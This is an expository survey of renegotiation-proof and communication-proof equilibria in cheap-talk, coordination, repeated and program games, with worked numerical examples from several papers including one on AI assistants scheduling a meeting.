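Blume asked instead which equilibria can replace others gradually, without anyone losing by being the first to change. If the receiver ignores all messages, a sender loses nothing by starting to use them informatively, and the receiver then gains by listening. Babbling can therefore give way to an informative equilibrium, but not the reverse. With a bias of 1/20, this leaves two of the three equilibrium outcomes, neither of which can replace the other in this way. In one, the sender reveals whether the state is above 2/5. In the other, the sender reveals which of three intervals, divided at 2/15 and 7/15,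 contains the state.

More recent work has not settled the choice between informative equilibria either. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes a criterion based on how the receiver interprets the messages that senders use in equilibrium. It selects the more appealing equilibrium in some of Farrell's examples, but it can't single out the most informative one in Crawford and Sobel's model.

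Blume and Sobel's criterion has been easier to extend to other settings. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) applies strong and weak versions of it to two players who both have private information.

### When the sender keeps learning

The sender knows the type from the start in all these games. Frug and Gavan (2026), in *On the Impossibility of Stability-Based Equilibria in Infinite Horizon*, studied a sender who learns gradually and can report in every period, while the receiver decides after each report whether to act or wait. They divide the equilibria of the game and of every continuation game into good and bad by the same two conditions. One equilibrium is better than another if the receiver and every type of sender weakly prefer it and at least one of them strictly prefers it.

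One of their examples has two periods and a bias of 1/8. In the first period the sender learns only whether the state is above 0.4, and in the second learns its exact value. In the most informative equilibrium, the sender immediately reports whether the state is above 0.4, and the receiver then chooses 0.2 or 0.7. The receiver's average squared error is about 0.023.

Suppose the sender has reported that the state is above 0.4. The receiver could wait for the sender to learn more, and they could then use another informative equilibrium, in which the sender reveals whether the state is above 0.45. Both expect to gain from this. But a sender who anticipates the second report has a reason to lie in the first. A sender who learns that the state is below 0.4 expects it to be 0.2 and so would like an action of about 0.325. Telling the truth leads to an action of 0.2. Claiming that the state is above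 0.4, and later that it is below 0.45, leads to 0.425, which is closer to what the sender wants.

In the only equilibrium that survives, the sender says nothing useful until the second period, and then reveals whether the state is above 0.25. The squared error rises to about 0.036. As in the game with types a, b and c, the players lose information because they can't commit to ending the conversation.

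Frug and Gavan can always construct the good and bad sets by working backwards from a known last period, but without one the division may not exist. In their main example the bias is 1/12, and the sender gradually discovers low states. By the first period, the sender knows the state exactly if it is at most 1/6; by the second, if it is at most 2/9; by the third, if it is at most 1/4. This cut-off rises towards 1/3 but never reaches it. The sender can usefully speak only once, to say whether the state is above the current cut-off. Both players prefer the sender to do this later, because a higher cut-off divides the range more evenly and gives the receiver more information.

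Suppose the equilibria could be divided into good and bad. Both players always prefer a later report, so two equilibria with reports in different periods can't both be good. All the good ones must therefore have the report in the same period, say the fifth. An equilibrium with a report in the sixth period must then be bad, even though both players prefer it, so a good equilibrium would replace it at some later point. Frug and Gavan show it follows that some equilibrium with a report after the fifth period is good in the original game, which is a contradiction.

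This failure differs from the cycle among P, Q and R. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had shown that exactly one stable set exists if there is no infinite chain of options in which each dominates the one before. Waiting one more period creates such a chain. The lack of a best time to report is not the whole explanation, because Frug and Gavan also found a version of the game that has a best equilibrium and still has no division.

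The players could avoid the problem by ignoring small gains. If they reopen an agreement only when someone would gain more than ε, an equilibrium survives if the report comes late enough and the decision follows immediately. As ε shrinks, the earliest acceptable report comes later and later. Real people surely ignore tiny improvements, so the example is mainly a warning to theorists who assume that a definition that works for every finite game will work for an infinite one. It doesn't contradict Blume and Sobel's existence result, because in their games the sender has nothing more to learn.

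### Advice given again and again

Many advisers deal with the same person for years, and a receiver who later finds out the truth can punish a lie. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, which Kivinen and Kuzmics first circulated in February 2025, studies repeated advice, with a civil servant advising a minister as its main example. The sender's type is drawn independently each round, and the players compare agreements before the sender learns it, when neither has private information. The game ahead is also the same after every history, so Farrell and Maskin's weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) concept applies without the difficulties that private information causes in a one-shot game.

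The proverb "fool me once, shame on you; fool me twice, shame on me" suggests that the receiver should believe the sender until the first lie and never listen again. Ignoring the sender forever is an equilibrium, but it can hurt both players, in which case both would prefer to start again. Kivinen and Kuzmics compare this to a parent who threatens never to believe a child again but doesn't want to carry out the threat.

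Patient players could still use other punishments. If they couldn't renegotiate, the receiver could, by the folk theorem, get the full benefit of the sender's knowledge, provided the sender got more than the minimax payoff. In the two-type game, the receiver would choose a1 for type 1 and a2 for type 2 and get 3 in every round, while the sender would average 1. If the sender lied, the receiver could choose a2 for a while, whatever the sender said. The sender would then get nothing, but the receiver's average would fall to 1.5, so both would want to stop.

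Theorem 1 of Farrell and Maskin implies that a WRP punishment of the sender must give the receiver at least as much as normal play does. If the receiver normally gets 3, the punishment must also give them 3, which they can get only by learning the truth and making full use of it. But a sender facing such a receiver can say "I am type 1" every time and average 1.5, more than the 1 they get by being honest, so no WRP punishment can deter lying.

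The main theorem in Kivinen and Kuzmics generalizes this argument. It assumes that the receiver has a single best action for each type, that these actions are all different, and that the sender sometimes prefers an action that the receiver would choose for another type. Under these assumptions, the receiver's payoff in every WRP equilibrium is at least some fixed amount η > 0 below what the receiver would get by always knowing the sender's type and taking the receiver's own best action. The shortfall does not disappear as the players become more patient.

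The theorem limits how much the receiver can gain from the sender's information, but the sender can still tell the whole truth in every round if the receiver uses it partly for the sender's benefit. In the two-type game, for example, the receiver could choose a1 for type 1 and, for type 2, a2 half the time and a3 half the time. The table shows this agreement and punishments that support it when the players are patient.

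| Phase | What happens | Sender gets | Receiver gets | Most the offender could get by resisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sender is truthful, receiver compromises | 1.5 | 2.75 | – |
| Sender's punishment | Sender is truthful; receiver chooses a2 for type 2, and for type 1 chooses a1 with probability 5/6 and a2 otherwise | 0.83 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Receiver's punishment | Sender babbles, receiver chooses a3 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

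In both punishments, the punisher gets as much as usual and the offender gets less, even if it resists. The receiver can average slightly more than 2.75 by choosing a3 for type 2 less often, but it must still choose a3 for that type more than about a third of the time, so its average can't exceed 2.83. This is still much better than the 2 it gets in the one-shot game, where no useful information passes.

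In a repeated version of the quadratic model, the most the receiver can get in an efficient WRP equilibrium falls as the sender's bias rises, but it always exceeds the babbling payoff. Without renegotiation, the bias wouldn't affect the receiver's best payoff. If the sender wants a higher action whatever the state, the receiver does worse and the sender does better when the state is more variable.

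Kivinen and Kuzmics prefer WRP to stronger concepts partly because, as in the earlier dispute, there is no agreed way to strengthen it and a stronger concept can leave no equilibrium. They add that any stronger test that keeps the WRP requirement would also rule out the receiver's best payoff. This is convincing for the negative result, but a stronger test might also rule out the compromises they construct. In the example above, while the sender babbles to punish the receiver, both players would prefer an agreement slightly more generous to the sender. Under a stronger test, that might be a reason to abandon the punishment.

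The results also require players to find out whether the advice was honest. For simplicity, the model lets them see each other's full strategies after each round. The main theorem still holds if they see only the actual type, message and action, but a minister who never learned the truth could not tell when to punish. The model also does not cover lasting private information, such as an adviser's hidden loyalties. The players would then start each round knowing different things, as they do in a one-shot game.

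## 2020–2021: coordination between two privately informed players

In an advice game, only one player has private information and only the other acts. When both players have private information and both act, each learns from what the other says, and an improvement has to suit every type of both players. Heller and Kuzmics studied this case with a richer version of the game in which two pedestrians try to pass each other. In their 2020 paper, they called the surviving equilibria renegotiation-proof. In 2021 they adopted Blume and Sobel's term, communication-proof, and the criterion now has a strong form and a weak one. The final version appeared in 2024.

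As before, a player of type u gets 1 − u from matching on L, u from matching on R and nothing from a mismatch. But u can now be any number between 0 and 1, and each player's u is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. *Left types* have u below 1/2 and *right types* have u above it. The further u is from 1/2, the more the player cares which side they match on. Before acting, the players simultaneously send one message each from a finite list.

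If, after the messages, a player expects the other to choose L with probability x, choosing L is worth x(1 − u) and choosing R is worth (1 − x)u. L is better exactly when u is less than x, so each player's cut-off equals the probability that the other chooses L. For example, a player who expects the other to choose L 70% of the time will choose L unless their own u is above 0.7.

The game has many equilibria. In one, the players ignore all messages and always choose L. If left and right types are equally common, there is another in which they ignore messages and each choose their favourite side. The players can also use messages to convey how strongly they feel, and then both choose the side preferred by the player who feels more strongly.

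### When one agreement trumps another

Suppose the players have sent messages m and m′. Player 1 now expects player 2 to choose L with probability x, and player 2 expects player 1 to choose L with probability y. Type u of player 1 therefore expects

W(u, x) = max{x(1 − u), (1 − x)u},

and type v of player 2 expects W(v, y).

Now let the players talk again before they act. They start from what the first messages revealed, so they face a new game with new odds. Let τ be an equilibrium of that game, and let T₁(u) and T₂(v) be the payoffs that the types expect from it. Then τ *trumps* the original equilibrium after m and m′ if

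- T₁(u) ≥ W(u, x) for every type u that might have sent m,
- T₂(v) ≥ W(v, y) for every type v that might have sent m′, and
- at least one of these inequalities is strict.

This is weak Pareto dominance applied to types.

An equilibrium is *strongly communication-proof* if nothing trumps it after any messages the players might send. It is *weakly communication-proof* if everything that trumps it is itself trumped. Under the weak form, an agreement can survive a tempting alternative if the players would abandon that alternative too.

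Blume and Sobel's division of equilibria into good and bad gives a criterion between strong and weak communication-proofness. Every bad equilibrium is trumped by a good one, so an equilibrium that nothing trumps must be good. Every strongly communication-proof equilibrium is therefore good. Anything that trumps a good equilibrium must be bad, and so is itself trumped. Every good equilibrium is therefore weakly communication-proof.

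If the players know each other's types, the three criteria agree. The possible equilibria after the messages are matching on L, matching on R, and randomizing. Randomizing gives type u a payoff of u(1 − u), which is less than either match gives. If both players prefer the same side, matching there trumps everything else and nothing trumps it. If they prefer different sides, either match trumps randomizing, and neither match trumps the other. So whenever an agreement is trumped, an untrumped agreement trumps it, and the weak form therefore allows no additional agreements.

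Private information could break this pattern, because a better agreement may depend on players telling the truth, and they may stop doing so if they expect to talk again. The main theorem in *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* shows that the criteria nevertheless agree in this game. The equilibria that survive are exactly those with three properties:

1. The players never miscoordinate.
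2. If they prefer the same side, they match on it.
3. Their messages reveal which side they prefer, but not how strongly.

### Why these equilibria survive

The third property follows from the other two and the players' incentives. If left and right types both used the same message and both players sent it, two left types would have to match on L and two right types on R, although the messages were the same in both cases. So left and right types must use different messages.

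If the players always match, and a message leads to L with probability P, then type u expects

P(1 − u) + (1 − P)u = u + P(1 − 2u).

Every left type wants P to be as high as possible, whether u is 0.01 or 0.49. If a message conveyed a strong preference for L and so led to L more often, every left type would send it. So although left types may send different messages, they all have the same overall chance of getting L. The same reasoning applies to right types and R.

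How the players settle a disagreement remains open. They can always choose L, always choose R, or draw lots through their messages, as in the two-type game. Heller and Kuzmics called this part of the agreement a "fallback norm" in a 2019 draft.

Telling the truth is easy to sustain with any of these three fallbacks. A left type who meets another left type gets L for certain by telling the truth and the fallback by lying. A left type who meets a right type gets the fallback by telling the truth and R for certain by lying. Telling the truth is at least as good as lying in both cases, so the players don't need to know how common each type is.

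No later proposal can trump such an equilibrium either. If the players have agreed on a side, both are about to get their favourite outcome. If they have disagreed and are about to choose L, the left type is about to get its favourite outcome and loses from any change that makes L less than certain, so the right type can't gain without the left type losing.

These equilibria are also interim Pareto efficient, meaning that no alternative helps some type without hurting another. An alternative that hurts no one must give every left type at least the same chance of L as before, and every right type at least the same chance of R. But when a left type meets a right type, L can't become more likely without R becoming less likely, so the alternative can't raise anyone's chances.

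### Why everything else fails

The other half of the proof shows that if an equilibrium lacks either of the first two properties, one of three simple agreements trumps it. In each agreement, the players talk again, say which side they prefer, and both choose that side if they agree. The agreements differ only in what happens if the players disagree. Under the *left rule* they choose L, under the *right rule* they choose R, and under the *lottery rule* they decide by a fair lottery.

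Suppose first that the players might miscoordinate after some pair of messages. Then x and y are both strictly between 0 and 1. Let q and q′ be the probabilities, given the messages, that player 1 and player 2, respectively, are left types.

**Both players lean towards R.** If x and y are both at most 1/2, both cut-offs are too, so only left types choose L. Hence x is at most q′. The right rule gives right types their favourite outcome every time. A left type of player 1 now expects

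q′(1 − u) + (1 − q′)u,

which is at least x(1 − u) + (1 − x)u. Before the change, this player got only the larger of those two terms, and now gets at least their sum. The same is true of player 2, so the right rule trumps the original agreement.

**Both players lean towards L.** If x and y are both at least 1/2, the left rule works in the same way.

**The players lean in different directions.** Suppose player 2 chooses L at most half the time and player 1 chooses it at least half the time. The lottery rule suits everyone, which neither fixed rule is sure to do. It gives every type an average payoff of at least 1/2, since they match on their favourite side at least half the time. A left type of player 1 was getting no more than x(1 − u) or (1 − x)u, neither of which exceeds 1/2.

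A right type of player 1 was getting (1 − x)u. Player 2's cut-off y is at least 1/2, so all left types of player 2 were choosing L, and x is at least q′. The right type of player 1 therefore matched on R with probability at most 1 − q′. The lottery rule raises this probability to 1 − q′/2. The argument for player 2 is the same with L and R exchanged.

Another possible failure is that the players always match but sometimes on the wrong side, as when they are about to choose L even though both might be right types. The left rule then lets two right types switch to R without making left types worse off. If they are about to choose R and both might be left types, the right rule likewise lets two left types switch to L without making right types worse off.

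All three rules have the properties listed in the theorem, so nothing trumps them. An equilibrium that lacks those properties is trumped by one of these rules, so it isn't even weakly communication-proof. This is why the strong, weak and intermediate criteria select the same equilibria.

### Secret handshakes

The theorem can also be read as a claim about evolution, without negotiation. Suppose the members of a large population meet in pairs and follow an established convention, and a few of them start to send an extra signal after the usual messages. They switch to something better if the other player returns the signal, and otherwise behave as everyone else does. They do as well as the rest in most encounters and better in a few, so their habit should spread. Arthur Robson described this mechanism in 1990, and game theorists call it the *secret handshake*.

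A convention is vulnerable only if it leaves room for improvement. Under the left rule, for instance, two people who have disagreed and recognise each other's handshake still can't find anything they both prefer to L.

The handshake also helps to explain why the definition of trumping doesn't allow any type to lose. If only some types benefited from the signal, only those types would use it. Using it would then reveal information about the user's type, and the odds the new agreement depended on would no longer hold. The vote on always playing L raised the same problem.

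This requirement ignores changes that only certain types would accept, but that doesn't make it protect too many agreements here. The three rules eliminate every equilibrium outside the theorem's list. In the equilibria on the list, at least one player is always about to get their favourite outcome and will refuse to change it, whatever their exact type.

### What the players lose

Surviving this test does not guarantee the highest average payoff. An equilibrium in which the players sometimes miscoordinate can do better.

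Suppose u is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.49, 0.51 or 0.9, instead of coming from a continuous distribution. The two extreme types care a lot about the side, while the mild types hardly care. It would be efficient for mild types to give way to extreme ones, but then every mild type would claim to be extreme.

The players can discourage exaggeration by sometimes risking a failure to coordinate. Each says which side they prefer and whether they feel strongly. If they prefer the same side, they both choose it. If they disagree and only one feels strongly, that player gets their way. If neither feels strongly, they draw lots. If both claim to feel strongly, they draw lots 60% of the time, and the other 40% of the time each chooses their own favourite with probability 0.9. Choosing this way is an equilibrium when both players do feel strongly, but it gives each an expected payoff of only 0.09.

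| Type | Lots after every disagreement | Strength counts, with some fights |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme (0.1 or 0.9) | 0.700 | 0.759 |
| Mild (0.49 or 0.51) | 0.505 | 0.5025 |
| Average | 0.6025 | 0.631 |

Always choosing L after a disagreement, or always choosing R, would also give an average of 0.6025.

A mild left type who claims to be extreme gains 0.01 against a mild right type, by getting L for certain instead of by lottery, but loses about 0.014 against an extreme right type because of the fights. The two cases are equally likely, so honesty is slightly better.

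The players would cancel the fights if they could renegotiate. When a fight is due, both players are known to be extreme, and drawing lots would give them 0.5 each instead of 0.09. But if they always cancel the fight, mild types lose nothing by exaggerating, so they all do it, and saying "I feel strongly" no longer conveys any information. The players go back to drawing lots after every disagreement, and the average falls to 0.6025. Like the price war in the cartel game, the fight makes a better agreement possible only if the players can be relied on to carry it out.

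Before learning their types, both players would choose the agreement with fights if they could commit to it. Afterwards, mild types would prefer to draw lots, though they would lose only 0.0025 by agreeing to the fights.

### When the favourite action is risky

So far, a mismatch has given both players a payoff of zero. The proof also works with other payoffs, provided that each type prefers matching to mismatching whatever the other player does, and that each type's favourite action is the better choice against someone equally likely to choose L or R. If the favourite action is the riskier one, miscoordination can survive.

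Suppose a player gets 4 if both choose that player's favourite side and 0 if both choose the other side. If they choose different sides, a player gets −9 for choosing their favourite and 3 for choosing the other. Left and right types are equally likely.

When a left type and a right type have found out that they disagree, each can choose the *other's* favourite with probability 0.9. A player's favourite action then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 9 = 2.7, and the other action has 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so both are willing to randomize. They fail to match 82% of the time, usually because each has chosen the other's favourite, but they earn 2.7 each, compared with 2 from a fair lottery between L and R. No mixture of the available equilibria would be better for both, so this agreement is strongly communication-proof.

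It also gives players a reason to be honest. A player who tells the truth averages 3.35, getting 4 half the time and 2.7 otherwise, while one who lies gets at most 0.15. If the players always matched, they would average only 3.

In that example the strong and weak criteria still agree, because the players know each other's types by the time they randomize. The criteria can differ when some uncertainty remains. In the next game, player 2 has only one type, and player 1 is type A with probability 3/4 and type B with probability 1/4.

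| | Both choose L | Both choose R | Player 1 chooses R, player 2 chooses L | Player 1 chooses L, player 2 chooses R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A of player 1 | 4 | 0 | −4 | −24 |
| Type B of player 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | −1 |

Both types of player 1 prefer L, but L is very risky for type A. In one equilibrium, the players say nothing useful. Player 2 chooses L with probability 3/4, type B always chooses L, and type A chooses L with probability 1/3. The players choose different actions half the time, and the expected payoffs are −3 for type A, 2.75 for type B, and 1.5 for player 2.

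Everyone would gain if player 1 revealed their type and the players then did the following:

- After "I am A", they draw lots fairly between L and R.
- After "I am B", they choose L with probability 0.6. Otherwise, both randomize equally between L and R.

Type A now expects 2, type B expects 3, and player 2 expects 1.65. Type A would get only 1.6 by claiming to be B, because the randomizing lowers type A's payoff, and type B would get only 2 by claiming to be A. The new agreement is therefore an equilibrium and trumps the old one, so the old one is not strongly communication-proof.

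But the new agreement won't last either. When type B and player 2 are due to randomize, they expect 1.5 each, and a fair lottery would give them 2 each. Once they switch to the lottery, "I am B" leads to L 80% of the time. Type A can then get 3.2 by claiming to be B, so it no longer tells the truth.

Other alternatives do no better. Something trumps every agreement that leaves the players any chance of a mismatch, whatever player 2 has learned about player 1, so a lasting alternative must always produce a match. Both types of player 1 want L, so both would choose whatever words made L most likely and would have the same chance of getting it. Type B would need that chance to be at least 11/16 to do as well as under the original agreement. Player 2 would then get at most 1.25, less than the 1.5 from the original agreement.

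So the original equilibrium is weakly communication-proof, even though it gives type A −3 and everyone prefers another equilibrium. It fails the strong criterion because of an alternative that the players would soon abandon. Farrell and Maskin acknowledged the same objection to their strong definition for repeated games. The weak criterion avoids that objection, but it leaves the players with an agreement that they would all give up if they could commit to an occasional mismatch that lowers their payoffs.

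## 1994–2025: writing the negotiation into the game

Strong and weak communication-proofness depend on whether the players would prefer another agreement after they have talked. Neither concept specifies who would propose it, how the other player would reply, or what they would do after a refusal. Some economists have instead modeled proposals and replies as moves in a larger game and studied that game's equilibria. They need no separate definition of an agreement that survives renegotiation, but they have to defend the rules of negotiation they choose.

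*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) uses a small game in which two people have AI assistants schedule a meeting. Each assistant chooses one of three slots, and the meeting takes place only if they choose the same one.

| What the assistants choose | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
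| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Different slots | 0 | 0 |

Player 1 prefers slot 1 and player 2 prefers slot 2, but both would rather meet in slot 3 than not meet.

### Talking until someone gives in

If we leave out slot 3 for now, the game is of a kind that Joseph Farrell studied in 1987. He assumed that without talk both players randomize in the same way. Each then insists on their own favourite slot three quarters of the time and expects a payoff of 0.75.

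In a version with talk, each player names a slot before choosing. If they name the same one, they both choose it, and otherwise they play as they would have without talk. In the symmetric equilibrium, each names their own favourite 90% of the time and has an expected payoff of 0.975. A second round of talk after a disagreement raises this to 0.9997. Further rounds bring it closer to 1 but never above it, although tossing a coin between the two slots would give each player 2 on average.

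A player who gives in to the other's favourite slot also gets 1, and a result from Rabin (1994) explains why. In *A Model of Pre-Game Communication*, Rabin studied players who negotiate before a two-player game with known payoffs. Talking does not always lead them to a Nash equilibrium, and any equilibrium they do reach may be inefficient. But if the players are in equilibrium and can talk for a long time, each gets at least as much as in their own least favourite efficient Nash equilibrium.

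Rabin used two concepts. *Negotiated equilibrium* assumes that each player knows the other's strategy, apart from the results of any randomizing. *Negotiated rationalizability* requires only that each player's strategy be a sensible response to a reasonable belief about the other's, even if that belief is wrong.

The guarantee holds for negotiated equilibrium because a player can always give in. If player 1 knows that player 2 will never give up slot 2, player 1 does better to accept slot 2 than to let the talks fail. Player 2 will agree, because no outcome is better for player 2. Under negotiated rationalizability, each may believe that the other is about to give in, so both may hold out and get nothing. *A suggested interpretation of some experimental results on preplay communication* (Costa-Gomes, 2002) explains that Rabin could still derive minimum payoffs that players *expect* under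 this weaker concept. Players whose beliefs are mistaken may get less than that minimum.

DiGiovanni and colleagues use Rabin's term *Pareto meet minimum* for the list of each player's lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. If E is the set of efficient outcomes, player i's entry is

min uᵢ(a), taken over all a in E.

In the scheduling game, the Pareto meet minimum is 1 for each player. Its definition covers all efficient outcomes, while Rabin's main result concerns equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, for example, the only equilibrium gives each player 0, but the lowest efficient payoff is −1, which a player gets by cooperating when the other finks. The Pareto meet minimum is then less than a player can secure alone.

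Farrell and Rabin cite experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which talk improved coordination in a game like this one, and several rounds of talk helped more than one. It is harder to say what the players believe while they talk. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, object that rationalizability excludes nothing in this game if the players can't talk, so a theory based on it gives no benchmark for judging whether talk helps. They assume instead that people reason only a few steps ahead. Under this assumption, talk can lower average payoffs in some games of conflicting interests where players still get fairly high payoffs when they fail to coordinate. Crawford (2017) used a similar model in *Let's talk it over* and found partial support for Farrell and Rabin's assumptions about how players use language.

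The result also depends on what the players can propose. In Rabin's model they can agree on any Nash equilibrium, whereas *Focal Points in Pre-Game Communication* limits them to a few that stand out and explores how this can make outcomes more efficient. Agreements can be inefficient even when they are binding, as in Gavan's (2025) *Negotiated Binding Agreements*, where players propose actions until each has confirmed the other's proposal.

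### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues also allow players to be wrong about each other, but they replace talk with programs. Each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing an action, which lets the players make conditional commitments. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, for example, both could submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. Neither would gain by submitting a different program, so they can cooperate in equilibrium.

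Players can still fail to coordinate if neither knows what program the other will submit. In the scheduling game, each may think the other's program will probably yield to one that always chooses its owner's favourite slot. Both then submit such a program, and the players never meet. This is a *subjective equilibrium*, in which each program is its owner's best choice given their beliefs, which may be false.

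To reduce the damage, a player can use the original program as a *default* inside a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. Read the other program. If it is not a renegotiation program too, run the default against it.
2. If it is, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. Apply each program's rule for replacing that outcome with one that is at least as good for both players. If the two rules give the same replacement, play it. Otherwise, play the default outcome.

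If both rules replace a missed meeting with slot 3, each player gets 1 instead of 0. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term *safe Pareto improvement* for changes like this, which leave everyone at least as well off no matter how they would have played without the change.

A player might still refuse to renegotiate for fear of looking weak. The other program might, for instance, insist on slot 2 against any program willing to compromise. DiGiovanni and colleagues rule this out by assuming that players are certain nobody will punish renegotiation. If two programs don't renegotiate, each must treat the other as it would have treated the other's default. Under this assumption, adding the renegotiation steps never lowers a player's expected payoff.

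### Agreeing on the improvement

The players still have to choose the same replacement, and they may disagree about it as they did about the slot. One might want slot 3 and the other a lottery between slots 1 and 2. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program list all the replacements it would accept. If the lists overlap, the programs use a shared rule to pick an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome there improves on. The players have no reason to disagree about this rule, because they could get the same results under a different one by changing their lists.

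Suppose player 1 lists every outcome that gives player 2 at most 1, including slot 1, and player 2 lists every outcome that gives player 1 at most 1. The overlap contains the outcomes that give neither player more than 1. Slot 3 is the best of these for both players, so they meet there and get their Pareto meet minimum.

Player 1 can add these compromises without giving up the chance of getting slot 1. Player 2 gets 1 in slot 1, so other outcomes worth 1 give player 2 no reason to stop accepting slot 1. Offering 2 each would be riskier, since player 2 might then refuse slot 1 and hold out for the 2.

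The lists must also depend on the other program. If player 1 always offered slot 3, the shared rule might choose it even when player 2 would have accepted something better for player 1. The program therefore first computes the outcome without the extra offers, then adds only outcomes at least as good for both players.

The main theorem applies to any subjective equilibrium in which someone gets less than their Pareto meet minimum. If every player adds the compromises described above, the new programs also form a subjective equilibrium under the same beliefs, and everyone gets at least their minimum. The theorem assumes that players are certain nobody will punish the additions. It also assumes that if the added outcomes are at least as good for everyone as the shared rule's old choice, the rule's new choice is never worse than the old one.

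This guarantee applies to players who know each other's payoffs but are uncertain about each other's programs. It is not an equilibrium refinement, because the programs need not form a Nash equilibrium and the theorem does not select one efficient outcome. It also doesn't eliminate the original failure to meet, because it shows only that players lose nothing by adding the compromises. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players who are indifferent will add them.

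More renegotiation need not raise the guarantee. Suppose the programs renegotiate for many rounds and improve the outcome for both players every time. Both players may still concede very little, because each believes that the other will eventually concede almost everything in return for small concessions along the way. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, however many rounds there are, the players can end up only slightly above the Pareto meet minimum. In the scheduling game, they might get 1.01 each when 2 each was possible.

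The protocol also requires simultaneous commitments and perfect credibility, according to *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a forum post about the result. If one player committed first, their willingness to renegotiate might reveal private information to the other.

### Revealing information on conditions

In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) had already studied commitments between players with private information. In their main example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and they go to war if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is strong.

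For example, suppose the territory is worth 1 and war costs each country 0.1. Country 2 is equally likely to be strong or weak, and would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. It therefore expects 0.6 from war if strong and 0.2 if weak. Country 1 could keep the peace by offering 0.6, which would leave it with 0.4. If it offers 0.2 instead, a weak country 2 accepts and country 1 gets 0.8, but a strong country 2 fights and country 1 expects 0.2. The average is 0.5, so country 1 makes the lower offer and risks war.

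A strong country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that country 1 could attack. Country 1 would then offer just 0.6 and attack as well, so country 2 prefers not to admit them.

Conditional disclosure solves this problem. Country 2 commits to admit the inspectors only if country 1 commits to leave the weak point alone and to give country 2 a share of 0.65 if it is strong or 0.25 if it is weak. Both types of country 2 gain 0.05 over the original outcome, and country 1's average rises to 0.55.

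In the general model, each player learns their type and then submits a *commitment device*. The device takes the other players' devices as input and determines whether to reveal its owner's type to each of them, and what action to take. In equilibrium, everyone reveals their type and follows the agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the others reveal their types only to each other and carry out a punishment. They may not know the deviator's type, so a single punishment has to work against every type.

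A payoff is *interim individually rational* if it gives each type of each player at least the most that type could expect under such a punishment. DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly the feasible payoffs that meet this condition. In an earlier theorem by Françoise Forges, players could not prove their types, so the agreement also had to discourage lying. In the war example, a weak country 2 would have claimed to be strong.

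These punishments don't need to be renegotiation-proof, because the devices commit the players to carrying them out. The model therefore assumes away the problem that weakly and strongly renegotiation-proof equilibrium were meant to address. Durability has no role either, since the players can't vote to replace the devices after submitting them. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players will choose. In the war example, many other divisions would also keep the peace, and the two countries would disagree about which was best.

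DiGiovanni and colleagues think this framework should make it possible to extend safe Pareto improvements to players with private information, but they leave this to future work. The forum post calls the extension straightforward, which seems optimistic because a player's list of acceptable compromises could reveal their type.

### What happens if they disagree

In repeated games, negotiators can often influence the future without outside commitments. Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, let two players negotiate and pay each other at the start of every period, before they choose their actions. If they agree, they choose the equilibrium continuation with the highest total payoff and divide the gain over disagreement according to fixed *bargaining weights*. If they disagree, they make no payments and follow a plan that may depend on past behaviour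 until they negotiate again next period. Miller and Watson call the result a *contractual equilibrium*.

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with δ = 0.9 and equal bargaining weights, the players normally cooperate and get 2 each. If one cheats and bargaining fails in the next period, they play penance, in which the cheat cooperates and the injured player finks.

| | Cheat's average payoff | Injured player's average payoff |
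|---|---|---|
| If they disagree | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| Gain from agreeing | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| If they agree | 1 | 3 |

They therefore agree to resume cooperation immediately, and the cheat pays compensation that brings their own average payoff to 1 and the other player's to 3. Cheating gains a player 1 in a single period but lowers their average from then on by 1, so it leaves them worse off. The possibility of penance determines the size of the compensation, even though neither player ever has to do penance.

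In Miller and Watson's model, both players do worse when they disagree than when they agree. A weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) equilibrium rules this out among its own continuations, because none of them can be worse for both players than another. Miller and Watson point out that real negotiators often waste money while they disagree, as when workers strike or employers lock them out. In their view, renegotiation-proofness amounts to assuming that players behave the same way whether or not they have agreed. Players would then gain nothing by agreeing, and bargaining power would have no role.

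Here bargaining power affects the division directly. With equal weights, the averages the players might agree on range from (1, 3) to (3, 1). If player 1 had all the bargaining power, they would range from (2, 2) to (4, 0). In other games, the weights can also change the total the players can achieve.

A contractual equilibrium exists for every discount factor if the stage game has finitely many actions, and all the contractual equilibria of a game give the same total payoff. Baliga and Evans's existence result for strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) equilibrium with side payments required patient players. But Miller and Watson have to defend the assumptions that bargaining weights are fixed and that players can pay each other. They also assume that what follows a breakdown in negotiations doesn't depend on who caused it, a condition now known as *no-fault disagreement*.

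### Punishing the person who proposes

Safronov and Strulovici (2017), in *From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms*, show how much depends on that last assumption. Their main model has no payments. After each period's actions, one player chosen at random may get a chance to propose a new plan for the rest of the game. If the other player accepts, both follow the new plan. If the other player rejects it, what happens next may depend on who made the proposal.

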